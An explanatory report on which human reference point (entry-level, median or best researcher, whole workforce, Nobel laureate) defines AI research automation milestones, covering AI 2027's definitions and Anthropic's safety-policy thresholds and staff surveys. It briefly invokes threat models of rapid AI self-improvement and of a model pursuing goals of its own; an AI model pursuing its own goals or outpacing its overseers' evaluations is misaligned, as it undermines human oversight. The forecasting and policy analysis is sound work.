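# Choosing the human reference point for AI research automation milestones

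## What does it mean to measure AI research against a human?

AI research automation means having AI systems do the work of building AI systems. They already do a good deal of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every workday of human labor. Many experts think full automation, where AI does the whole job, would speed up AI progress enormously and might set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI system builds a better successor faster than the last. Forecasters want to predict when full automation will happen, and labs want to know how close they are.

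Milestones for automating AI research need a standard of comparison, which is usually human performance. The person or group whose work the AI has to match is the *reference human*. People variously say that AI will have automated research when it matches the best engineer at a leading company, an average researcher, a new recruit, or the entire staff combined, and these are very different standards.

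### The research loop

AI research is a repeated cycle. A researcher chooses an experiment, writes the code, runs it on the company's chips, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the papers behind the *AI 2027* scenario about AI companies automating their own research, describes smaller loops within larger ones. In its account of a typical month, one big training run takes most of the computing power ("compute") and teams split the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, and between those runs individuals test and debug their code at a still smaller scale. Ideas that pass these tests are tried at larger scales, and the best are used in the big run.

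Others have divided the research loop into more parts. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and sorted it into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, which also published Owen's interviews, lists more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). OpenAI has since adopted this list for its own measurements, under the headings decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

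Forecasters usually divide all of this work into two skills, *coding*, which here covers writing, running and monitoring experiments, and *research taste*, which covers choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master coding first, because examples of code are plentiful and it is much easier to check whether a program works than whether a research direction was good. Owen's eight interviewees disagreed widely about pace. Two foresaw agents writing whole experiments on request within five years, while another thought a 20–50% gain in productivity extremely optimistic. But all eight expected automation over those five years to concentrate on implementation, not on hypotheses or analysis.

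Coding skill and research taste also speed up research in different ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if AI made the coding part of the loop about 100 times faster, AI software progress would be only about five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and someone would still have to interpret the results. The fivefold figure is a judgment call, as they say much of their forecast is. Better taste helps with this bottleneck because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. For this reason, *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, treats taste as a multiplier on compute.

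The border between the two is blurry. Owen's interviewees disagreed about whether the detailed planning of experiments is formulaic enough to automate; supervisors already delegate some of it when they give a junior colleague a project idea to execute. Epoch AI divided the tasks that need taste into especially fine categories because people disagree about them. The forecasting model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has no such split. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defends the simplicity by arguing that complicated models depend more on their assumptions.

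### Five reference humans

A milestone for AI research automation needs a task, a human and a test of equality. In "AI matches the best engineer at coding", coding is the task, the best engineer is the human, and "matches" is a vague test. This report is about the choice of human. Forecasters and labs have used at least five human reference points, the last of them in the newer model from AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*.

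| Reference human | Example | What the AI has to do, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level researcher | OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction |
| Median researcher | Kokotajlo and Lifland's "automated median researcher" | Equal the researcher in the middle of a leading company's ranking |
| Best engineer | Superhuman coder (SC), in *AI 2027* | Do the coding work of the company's best engineer, much faster and in many copies |
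| Best researcher | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), in *AI 2027* | Match the best researcher in taste as well as coding, again faster and in many copies |
| Whole workforce | Automated Coder (AC), in AI Futures' later model | Be as productive alone as the company's whole human coding staff without AI |

Kokotajlo and Lifland give no date for the automated median researcher. They use it as a zero point for measuring how far a later AI would surpass ordinary researchers. The workforce in the last row consists only of coders, so the people who decide which experiments to run would still have jobs when an Automated Coder arrived.

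### Ranking people and removing them

In a *rank test*, a forecaster ranks people by skill, picks a position such as the median researcher, the best engineer or the best researcher, and compares the AI with the person in that position. The research intern is a similar reference point, although OpenAI's definition describes a set of tasks and doesn't compare the AI with an actual intern.

A *removal test* instead measures how output changes when the people are taken away. In AI Futures' version, a present-day company replaces all its human coders with Automated Coders running on 5% of its compute. The AI passes if the project goes as fast as it would have with human coders and no AI.

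A removal test and a rank test can give different answers about the same AI. In a removal test, quantity can make up for quality: no single copy has to match any particular person if enough copies together get the work done, though whether numbers can replace talent is disputed. A plain rank test ignores both quantity and cost. An AI that equals the best engineer but costs more to run than the engineer's salary would pass, yet nobody would use it. Kokotajlo and Lifland address this by including speed, numbers and cost in their definition of a superhuman coder. The company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each doing tasks 30 times faster than its top coder.

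Rank tests also overlook some work, such as engineers helping one another when the infrastructure breaks. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, which the company associates with agents that are good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A contest over who writes better code would not measure this help, but if the engineers were removed, its absence would be noticeable within a week.

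Researchers can easily give an AI and an engineer the same tasks, but a proper removal test would require a lab to send its coders home. Labs can survey their researchers instead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a survey in which OpenAI asked the reverse question, what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. These hypothetical answers indicate how much agents are worth to people who are still there to direct them. They are not evidence that the agents could manage without the other 60% of the team.

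### Percentiles, standard deviations and tails

Rank tests use medians and percentiles. The *median* researcher ranks above half the group and below the other half. *Percentiles* extend this idea, so a person at the 90th percentile is better than 90% of the group. For example, in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, two of the forecasters expect the first superhuman coder to have research taste at or above the 50th percentile of researchers at leading labs, although the milestone's definition does not require any research taste.

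Percentiles can't measure how far an AI is above the best human. The best researcher in a company of a thousand is better than 99.9% of the staff. An AI slightly better than that person beats 100% of them, and so does an AI a million times better. AI Futures therefore translates percentiles into standard deviations, which measure distance from the middle of a bell curve and have no upper limit. About 84% of people fall below the point one standard deviation above the middle, about 98% below two, and about 99.9% below three. Placing an AI above the best human on this scale requires imagining that one could keep drawing researchers forever, from parallel Earths if necessary.

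The effect of one more standard deviation depends on how output is distributed. If output followed a bell curve, each standard deviation would add the same amount. Under a *lognormal* distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation multiplies output by the same factor. If that factor were 1.5, for example, people one, two and three standard deviations above the median would produce 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times as much as the median person. If it were 3, they would produce 3, 9 and 27 times as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland also measure gaps between researchers as multiples. If the best researcher is worth four median ones, an AI that is twice as far above the best as the best is above the median is worth sixteen of the best.

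A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when a few people account for a large share of the total. How heavy-tailed a lognormal distribution is depends on the factor. With a factor of 1.5, the top tenth of the staff produce about 19% of the output. With a factor of 3, they produce about 43%. In the second case the word "average" is misleading, because mean output per person is 1.8 times the median, and someone who produces that much is at about the 71st percentile. The size of the gap among AI researchers matters a good deal, but it is contested.

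Each of these measures also depends on who is in the group. OpenAI counts any member of its research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so its median researcher is not the median of the people who design experiments. AI Futures defined superintelligence relative to a median professional, but took that median from an imaginary profession in which everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had been trained to do the job. Otherwise the bar would move with the size and competence of each profession.

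### AI's uneven skills

AI has no single level of skill at research, which makes it hard to rank against human researchers, even though Owen could point to superhuman results on coding contest questions by 2024. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, 2026, its agents succeeded without human help at 79% of the monitoring jobs researchers gave them for training runs, but at only 25% of the jobs that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Both kinds of work belong to the coding half of the loop. The figures are only a rough guide to ability because they depend on what researchers chose to delegate. Owen's interviewees anticipated something like this in 2024, when they put monitoring among the easier tasks to automate and were unsure about engineering for efficiency and large scale.

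The gap is wider for taste. Anthropic tested how well models judge safety research proposals by showing them pairs and comparing their choices with human preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the human choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests, which include tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same tests showed rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

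Whether an AI with uneven skills is "as good as" a particular researcher depends on how those skills are combined. Humans are uneven too, but a company can rank its staff tolerably well because people who are brilliant at monitoring training runs are rarely hopeless at judging a proposal. Weighting skills by hours favors the AI, since coding takes up so much of the day. Some of Owen's interviewees described their work in a way that implied agents able to pass the engineering tests of the time might automate half of it. Weighting skills by importance favors the human, because the same interviewees said high-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but is crucial to whether a project produces anything. If the AI must match the person at every task, the result depends on its weakest skill.

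Comparing an AI with a human researcher by output alone ignores how much compute each uses. If an AI runs four times as many experiments as a researcher, each using the same compute but a quarter as informative, the two learn the same amount but the AI uses four times the compute. They are equally useful to a company with spare chips, but the researcher is more useful to one where every team is waiting for chips.

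Comparing an AI with a person can also be unfair to the AI. Epoch AI's list of tasks includes writing a memo on key takeaways, which AIs might not need to do if they can pass on what they learned in other ways. Epoch AI also allows that future systems could make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, in which case a list of human tasks would not cover that work.

### Which year's human?

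The reference human needs a date as well as a rank, because researchers' use of AI changes quickly. OpenAI's median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August and $2,400 by October. So "as productive as the median researcher" could refer to a person working alone, with the tools of a few years ago, or with several agents. Some forecasters address this by specifying what AI the humans in the comparison can use. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure acceleration against a company that makes no use of post-2024 AI to speed up its research. AI Futures drops its Automated Coder "into present day" and compares it with human coders who have no AI.

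Whether an AI has matched a human researcher depends on which AI tools the human may use. Suppose that today's AI makes a researcher twice as productive, and that a new AI working alone equals the same researcher without help. The new AI then matches the unaided researcher but is only half as productive as the researcher using today's AI. If the reference human may always use the newest AI, including the one being tested, the milestone becomes very hard to reach, because a person with an AI should do at least as well as the AI alone. The two are equal only when the person adds nothing. The rank test then becomes a severe removal test, because passing it means that people could leave without slowing down even a company that uses the best AI available.

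## What does matching the best engineer or researcher require?

Two of the best-known milestones, the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), use the best person at a leading AI company as the reference human. Their definitions require much more than one AI matching one very good employee, which is all the names suggest, and at least one careful critic made a mistake by relying on the names.

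### The superhuman coder

A superhuman coder (SC) has to match the company's top coder at coding, but not at research taste. That is still hard, because much of the coding at a leading lab has no simple right answer. One example from Kokotajlo and Lifland is writing clean, secure code that does what the scientist in charge intended. The *Timelines Forecast* from AI 2027 lists steps an AI would pass on the way to SC. It would have to change more than 20,000 lines in files totaling over 500,000 lines, then do work of that size from a vague description with no tests to check against, then handle several connected codebases, and then do the same on AI companies' real projects.

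Each agent must also finish these tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the top coder. Speed here means the time taken to complete a task, not how fast the agent types or thinks. An AI that wrote code 300 times faster than the top coder but had to throw away nine-tenths of it would only just pass.

The company must be able to run 30 such agents for every researcher it employs, using 5% of its compute. (The *Timelines Forecast* counts research engineers, a smaller group than researchers, which makes the condition easier to meet.) A company with 1,000 researchers and a million chips would need to run 30,000 agents on 50,000 chips, or fewer than two chips per agent. Each agent would have to do in a day what takes the best engineer 30 days, so together they would do the work of 900,000 copies of that engineer.

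The *Timelines Forecast* treats speed and cost as a separate hurdle, starting from an AI that can already do all the work at human speed and cost. Lifland's median estimate for clearing it was 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Co-author Nikola Jurkovic said 6, and two professional forecasters from FutureSearch said 13.5. All of them thought it might take three years or more.

The two thirties in the SC definition apply to the humans. As Eli Lifland explained on a 2026 podcast episode, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AI is an SC if the company would be just as happy with it as with a workforce made by copying each of its human coders 30 times and speeding them all up 30 times. AI Futures describes the same imaginary workforce, except that every coder in it is also as competent as the company's best. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, had taken the thirties as help for the AI, so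 that a model could pass by being fast and numerous even if each copy was nothing special. That misreading makes the Automated Coder sound harder to reach than an SC, since it has to replace the coding staff without such help.

### The diversity clause

Kokotajlo and Lifland require an SC to match the top coder and to have enough range to match, on average, other top coders with complementary skills. The *Timelines Forecast* more broadly requires the AI to handle coding tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise.

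A company's best engineer might be brilliant at spreading a training run over thousands of chips but ordinary at building datasets. An AI that beat this person at everything they were good at, but was very bad at building datasets, would have matched the best engineer without being an SC. The reference human is therefore a composite of the top person in each specialty rather than any real employee.

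Without this clause, the milestone would be of little use to forecasters, because a company whose AI lacked one specialty would have to keep the human specialists and wait for them. But the words "on average" are ambiguous. Suppose coding consists of ten specialties, and an AI is 33 times faster than the top humans at nine of them but only 3 times faster at the tenth. Its average speed is 30 times theirs, so it arguably passes. But a project that needed equal amounts of all ten would go only about 16 times faster, because the AI would spend more than half its time on the tenth. Neither forecast specifies which kind of average it uses.

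### From coder to researcher

The original SAR definition has the same structure. The AI must do the job of the company's best human AI researcher, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents, and be able to do the same for other top researchers' jobs. The main thing it needs beyond an SC's abilities is research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a SAR would make AI software progress 25 times faster than humans could alone, compared with 5 times for an SC.

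Because coding is part of research, every SAR is also an SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR, or very close to one. That could be the case if great engineers and great scientists share the same general habits, such as making plans and noticing when they are stuck, and differ only in what they know. Otherwise, the company has to train whatever the SC lacks. The new training tasks might include predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or asking a model whose knowledge stopped six months ago to name the most promising breakthroughs since. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25% chance that this training would take no more compute than training the SC did, and a 30% chance that it would take much more.

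The remaining 30% covers cases where the obstacle is scientific. Research is harder to check than code, and if that difference is fundamental, matching the best researcher requires new methods, not just more of the training that produced the coder.

### Does "AI researcher" mean the job title?

Steve Newman, who writes about AI progress, assumed that a SAR would be superhuman at whatever people with the job title "AI researcher" do. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman argued that other work would then limit progress. Amdahl's law is the principle that speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining parts become the bottleneck. Newman imagines 200 activities involved in building better AI, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI becomes far better than humans at 150 of them, somewhat better at 40, and no real help with the last 10, those ten still make up at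 least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast speedups of 250 and 2,000 times for the milestones after SAR.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replied that the definitions already exclude this situation. Greenblatt reads each milestone as describing how good the AI is at whichever task would otherwise be the bottleneck. Greenblatt said a superhuman AI researcher would have to be better than humans at basically everything except vision, then softened this to being competitive with the best experts at basically everything. Newman replied that this was startling, and that "superhuman AI researcher" was a very bad term for something so broad.

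Newman also asked how broad a SAR's skills must be, and whether it would have to be a superb creative writer to make future models better at creative writing. Greenblatt thought not, since human researchers improve models' writing without being great writers themselves. It seems right to require that the AI match people at improving AI, but not at everything the improved AI will do.

Lifland called the request for a clearer definition fair, and said the milestones should cover everything that researchers and engineers at the leading companies now do to make AIs better at AI research. Lifland was inclined to leave out data collection, but admitted not having put much effort into the exact range. Lifland argued that the range matters less than Newman thought, because research taste is the key skill and carries over fairly well between areas. An AI that can manage long and varied projects should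 also be able to manage others, and one that learns quickly from little data can pick up whatever knowledge it lacks. Lifland conceded that the forecast had not argued this last part thoroughly, because its writers never got around to it.

Newman's follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), withdrew the objection about bottlenecks but found that the broader definition created a different problem. If a SAR is by definition close to superhuman at everything, people have to reach that level without a SAR's help, which could take a long time. Newman and Lifland disagree mainly about how unevenly AI improves, and the uneven success rates that OpenAI estimated for its agents in 2026 slightly support Newman's view.

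### The definition of December 2025

AI Futures kept the name "superhuman AI researcher" when it replaced its forecasting model at the end of 2025, but changed what the AI has to do to qualify.

| | SAR in April 2025 | SAR in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Equal to the best human researcher's | As good as a human research staff who all had the top researcher's skill |
| Speed | 30 times the best researcher's | No separate condition |
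| Copies | 30 per human researcher | No separate condition |
| Compute | 5% of the company's, as for an SC | 1%, plus 5% for coding |
| Coding | Part of the researcher's job | Must qualify as an Automated Coder |

The newer definition compares an AI with a hypothetical staff at a present-day AI company, in which the number of researchers is unchanged but each has the taste of the best. An AI is a SAR if it would supply the company with research taste as good as that staff would. It gets a smaller compute budget for this than for coding because researchers currently spend less labor choosing experiments than implementing them.

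In the company with 1,000 researchers, the old definition of SAR required doing the work of 900,000 top researchers, and the new one requires doing the work of 1,000. The standard for taste hasn't dropped, since everyone in the imaginary staff is as good as the company's best researcher. The standard for coding has dropped, because an Automated Coder only has to match the company's existing coders working without AI. Most of them are not as good as the best engineer, and the Automated Coder can make up for less skilled copies by running more of them. So a SAR under the new definition could have the taste of the company's best researcher even if no copy codes as well as its best engineer.

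The new wording also doesn't repeat the clause about complementary skills. AI Futures says the definition is the same as before apart from separating taste from coding, so perhaps the clause still applies. But a staff who all have the skill of one top researcher is a simpler reference than a composite of specialists. That simpler reference makes sense only if taste is a single ability that some people have more of, which is roughly what Lifland told Newman.

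### Nobel Prize winners

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose reference humans from outside the company. He describes "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, math, engineering and writing. It can also use a computer as a remote worker would, with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world", and work on its own for days or weeks, as a smart employee would. The comparison to an employee describes independence more than talent, but a Nobel laureate differs substantially from the most capable human in the world at each task, and powerful AI must exceed both.

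The Nobel laureate is probably a figure of speech for the top of a field. There is no Nobel Prize for programming, math or engineering, so three of Amodei's five examples have no laureate to compare the AI with. Like the diversity clause, the phrase "across most relevant fields" makes the reference a composite, because a laureate in medicine may be a poor programmer. Amodei does have a reason to compare AI with the top of the field, at least in biology. By Amodei's estimate, perhaps one major discovery a year accounts for over half the progress in biology, and a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly.

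Amodei's definition has looser counterparts to the factors of thirty. The model works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the company can run millions of copies on the hardware that trained it. These numbers don't depend on how many researchers a company employs. Amodei repeats the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and then asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

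In its 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic used slightly weaker wording than its chief executive had, describing abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". The published summary of the recommendations doesn't mention speed, the number of copies or the most capable humans in the world. An AI as good as a typical laureate would meet the company's description but not its chief executive's.

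Anthropic also predicted when powerful AI would arrive, which made the vagueness a practical problem. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025), Greenblatt tried to restate the prediction in a form that could be checked. In his version, powerful AI could advance AI research without human help at least about as fast as human labor would. It could do nearly all the scientific research that people can do remotely for a given company or lab in most fields. It could also do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter of that work at once. This version replaces the comparison to a Nobel laureate with a removal test, which checks whether AI could do the work without people. Similarly, AI Futures says its top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) should equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but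 its working definition is an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare.

### Arguments for and against using the best person

The main reason to use the best person as the reference point is to mark when human contributions stop mattering. If an AI matches only the median researcher, the company still has people with better judgment, and it will put them in charge. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that even after SCs exist, elite human scientists would most likely direct large teams of them. Once AI also matches the best researcher, nobody at the company has better judgment than the AI. In AI Futures' model, the next stage of progress depends on how quickly AIs can improve themselves, and the group describes a SAR as making all human researchers obsolete.

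However, that conclusion requires more than equality between the AI and the person. Two equally good researchers with different ideas usually get further than one, so a person the AI had only matched could still be worth keeping. The person becomes dispensable when the company can easily get more of the same from the AI. In the April definition, the thirties guarantee this. In the December definition, the small compute budget guarantees it, because a company that can get the taste of an all-star staff with 1% of its chips can use another 1% if it wants more.

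One objection to using the best engineer or researcher as the reference point is that AI would match them late. Greenblatt's article includes a timeline of what might happen if Anthropic's prediction were right, in which AI makes research engineers about five times faster about six months before powerful AI arrives. A lab or government that waited to act until AI matched the best researcher would miss most of that acceleration and any chance to prepare for what came next.

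The milestone is also hard to observe. Nobody can hire the composite engineer and give them the same work as an AI, and the definition covers projects that take people months. Lifland tried to estimate how long a task an AI would have to complete reliably to count as an SC, measuring length by the time the best humans would take with strong incentives to hurry. The median estimate was six months, with an 80% range from one week to 12 years. Even someone who helped write the definition could not translate it into a test score. Greenblatt is more hopeful about recognizing full automation of AI research, which should be fairly easy for company employees. Outsiders might have to wait longer, since a company may not release its strongest AI quickly.

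The standard also depends on who works at the company. If the best researcher resigned, a SAR would become easier to build even though no AI had changed. The best person in a larger group also tends to be further above the rest, so a company can raise the standard by hiring. Headcount affects the other clauses too. If the company with a million chips grew from 1,000 researchers to 3,000, an SC would have to run 90,000 agents on the same 50,000 chips, and an AI that passed before might now fail. Lifland's impression is that Anthropic's research staff has been roughly tripling, so this much growth is realistic, though its supply of chips is growing as well. Amodei's Nobel laureate standard avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on who works at the company. The advantage of the company standard is that an evaluator there can ask the best engineer to try the same task.

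## What does matching an entry-level or median researcher require?

Ordinary researchers look like a more practical standard than the best researcher. AI should match them earlier, which leaves time to prepare, and a lab can ask dozens of people who do the job whether it has happened. Anthropic added an entry-level researcher to its safety policy as a reference point in October 2024 and removed it 16 months later.

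### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company added a threshold for AI research because it feared that AI able to advance AI development would outpace its efforts to evaluate new risks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post that reproduces the 2024 text, lists two ways to cross the threshold. A model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or AI could progress as much in one year as it would in two years at the 2018–2024 rate. In March 2025 Anthropic split these into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 for entry-level automation and AI R&D-5 for acceleration.

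In the entry-level clause, "fully" excludes an AI that does nine-tenths of the job and leaves the rest to a person, and "work" means the whole role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the threshold as very high, and warns against confusing it with the ability to do most of an entry-level researcher's short tasks. A junior researcher is also expected to stay on course for several weeks, investigate problems and collaborate with colleagues.

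"Entry-level" refers to L4 on Anthropic's own job ladder. "At Anthropic" means the reference human passed that company's hiring process, and is presumably a much stronger researcher than the average person starting a first job in machine learning. "Remote-only" excludes work that requires being in the building, so the person and the AI both work through a computer. "Researcher" is the loosest word, since Anthropic also applied the threshold to entry-level engineering roles.

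If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic's policy required the ASL-3 security measures, which the company already had in place, and a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. The policy did not require Anthropic to stop developing models. When it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic promised to write such a case for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This spared the company difficult judgments about borderline models, but it also made it matter much less whether a model had crossed the threshold.

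### Asking the staff

Anthropic first tried to answer the entry-level question with tests. One set consisted of scaled-down versions of projects its researchers had done. Anthropic reasoned that a model that failed most of them could not meet expectations for a junior researcher, so a score below 0.6 would rule out AI R&D-4. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, so the tests could no longer rule out AI R&D-4 for that model. They also didn't show that it could do a junior researcher's job, because they covered short pieces of work.

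The company then surveyed its employees about Opus 4.5. In February 2026, it surveyed a different group of them about Opus 4.6 and asked a different question.

| | Opus 4.5 survey | Opus 4.6 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code | 16 technical staff, including people from general research channels and infrastructure roles |
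| Question | Can the model completely automate a junior machine learning researcher? | Could the model become a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher within three months? |
| Rule for "no", set in advance | Under half say yes, and median uplift is below 3 | None |
| Answers | None said yes | 11 said unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible; Anthropic counted no yes answers after follow-up |
| Median uplift | 2 | 2 |
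| Mean uplift | 3.2 | 2.5 |

*Uplift* is how many times faster work goes with AI than without it. The figures are the employees' own estimates, which ranged from 1.3 to 8 for Opus 4.6.

A "drop-in" replacement can take a person's place without the company reorganizing the work around it. The Opus 4.6 question set a lower bar than that phrase suggests, because it allowed three months for improving the model's tools and *scaffolding* (the software that gives a model instructions, memory and ways to act), and a "yes" required only that success be more likely than not.

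Five of the 16 respondents initially said that a drop-in replacement was likely or already possible. Several of them had given other answers inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, each had either been judging an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

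The follow-ups changed the headline result more than the decision. Under the rule for Opus 4.5, five yes answers out of 16 and a median uplift of 2 would still have ruled out crossing the threshold. But Anthropic set no such rule for the second survey. It said only that a model that had crossed the threshold should get many yes answers across most or all of the company's research areas.

The employees' comments are more informative than the count. Some thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for L4 work, and said that with some handholding it sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day. It was weak at managing a week of ordinary, ambiguous work by itself and at understanding the organization's priorities well enough to make tradeoffs. It missed simple solutions and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new.

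One test result also worried Anthropic. The company asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation on a chip, and estimated that a human expert would need 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, more than twice its speedup with the standard one. Better tools might therefore close part of the gap with a junior researcher without a new model. Anthropic called its position "a gray zone" and expected that near-future models could cross the threshold.

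### Objections to the survey

Anthropic used the Opus 4.6 survey in a February 2026 risk report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) accepted that conclusion but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

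METR's main complaint was that employees who doubted the model could replace an L4 researcher could choose only "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 45%, the result would have been the same as if all had thought it was 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording may also have nudged people toward "no". Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that its purpose was to rule ASL-4 in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR thought this could pressure them, though the summaries it received gave no reason to think that the pressure had been strong in this case. METR's randomized trials of how AI affects software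 developers had also made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately, especially for a model they have barely used.

METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. Even a random sample of 16 would have contained no yes answers about one time in twenty if a sixth of all staff believed the model could do the job.

Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it contacted never directly answered the question again, but "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR said the accurate summary was that, after follow-up, 15 of the 16 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR published two versions of its review. One covered the risk report as it stood, and the other assumed Anthropic would correct the count and state that the question had allowed only "modest" improvements to scaffolding. METR describes no other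 reply to its review. The corrections would not change the lowest answer on the form or the one-sided follow-ups.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had raised the problem with the 50% cutoff in February. He argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that a 10% chance that a model has crossed a safety threshold is reason enough to act as if it had, so asking whether it was more likely than not was the wrong question. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in the same piece, thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required pausing development. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had failed to honor the spirit of its earlier commitments, but he still supported releasing the model and more or less accepted that Opus 4.6 was close to the threshold but had not reached it.

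A 50% cutoff is reasonable for forecasting when AI will match a junior researcher, but a company deciding whether it can skip a precaution needs to know that AI almost certainly hasn't done so yet. Anthropic used one survey for this kind of decision but asked a question suited to forecasting. Its promise to write the risk case regardless limited the harm.

METR's most important objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, is that AI could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating anyone's job. It could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people kept control of the overall research direction. Matching an entry-level researcher is therefore a poor early warning sign if the danger comes from fast progress.

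### From a junior researcher to the pace of progress

Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold when it rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) had given its fullest explanation two weeks earlier, saying that the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the new trigger as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. This is close to the old acceleration clause, so the company kept the more demanding of its two thresholds and abandoned the one its models were approaching. It acknowledged that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

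The new wording was also hard to apply. Readers pointed out that it could mean doubling the productivity of researchers, when Anthropic meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. These differ because doubling research labor does not double progress when a shortage of chips holds up experiments. Anthropic clarified this in April. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI speeds up research a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing because other sources of growth have weakened. It excluded them because the threshold is meant to mark the start of rapid self-improvement.

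Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), either of two conditions is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, with research automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If the effective scale of the best models normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold, or two normal years' growth in one. The doubled rate must exceed both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

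The reference human has moved from the most junior researcher to the entire research staff, and the second condition has no reference human. An advantage of the pace condition is that nobody has to decide whether a model has enough judgment to be a good colleague. A disadvantage is that the result depends on factors other than the AI, so the same AI could meet the condition at a company with plenty of spare chips and fail at one where chips are scarce.

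Crossing the threshold also has different consequences now. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in a separate safety roadmap. These goals include ambitious security projects and monitoring of all critical AI development. An independent reviewer must also examine Anthropic's risk reports.

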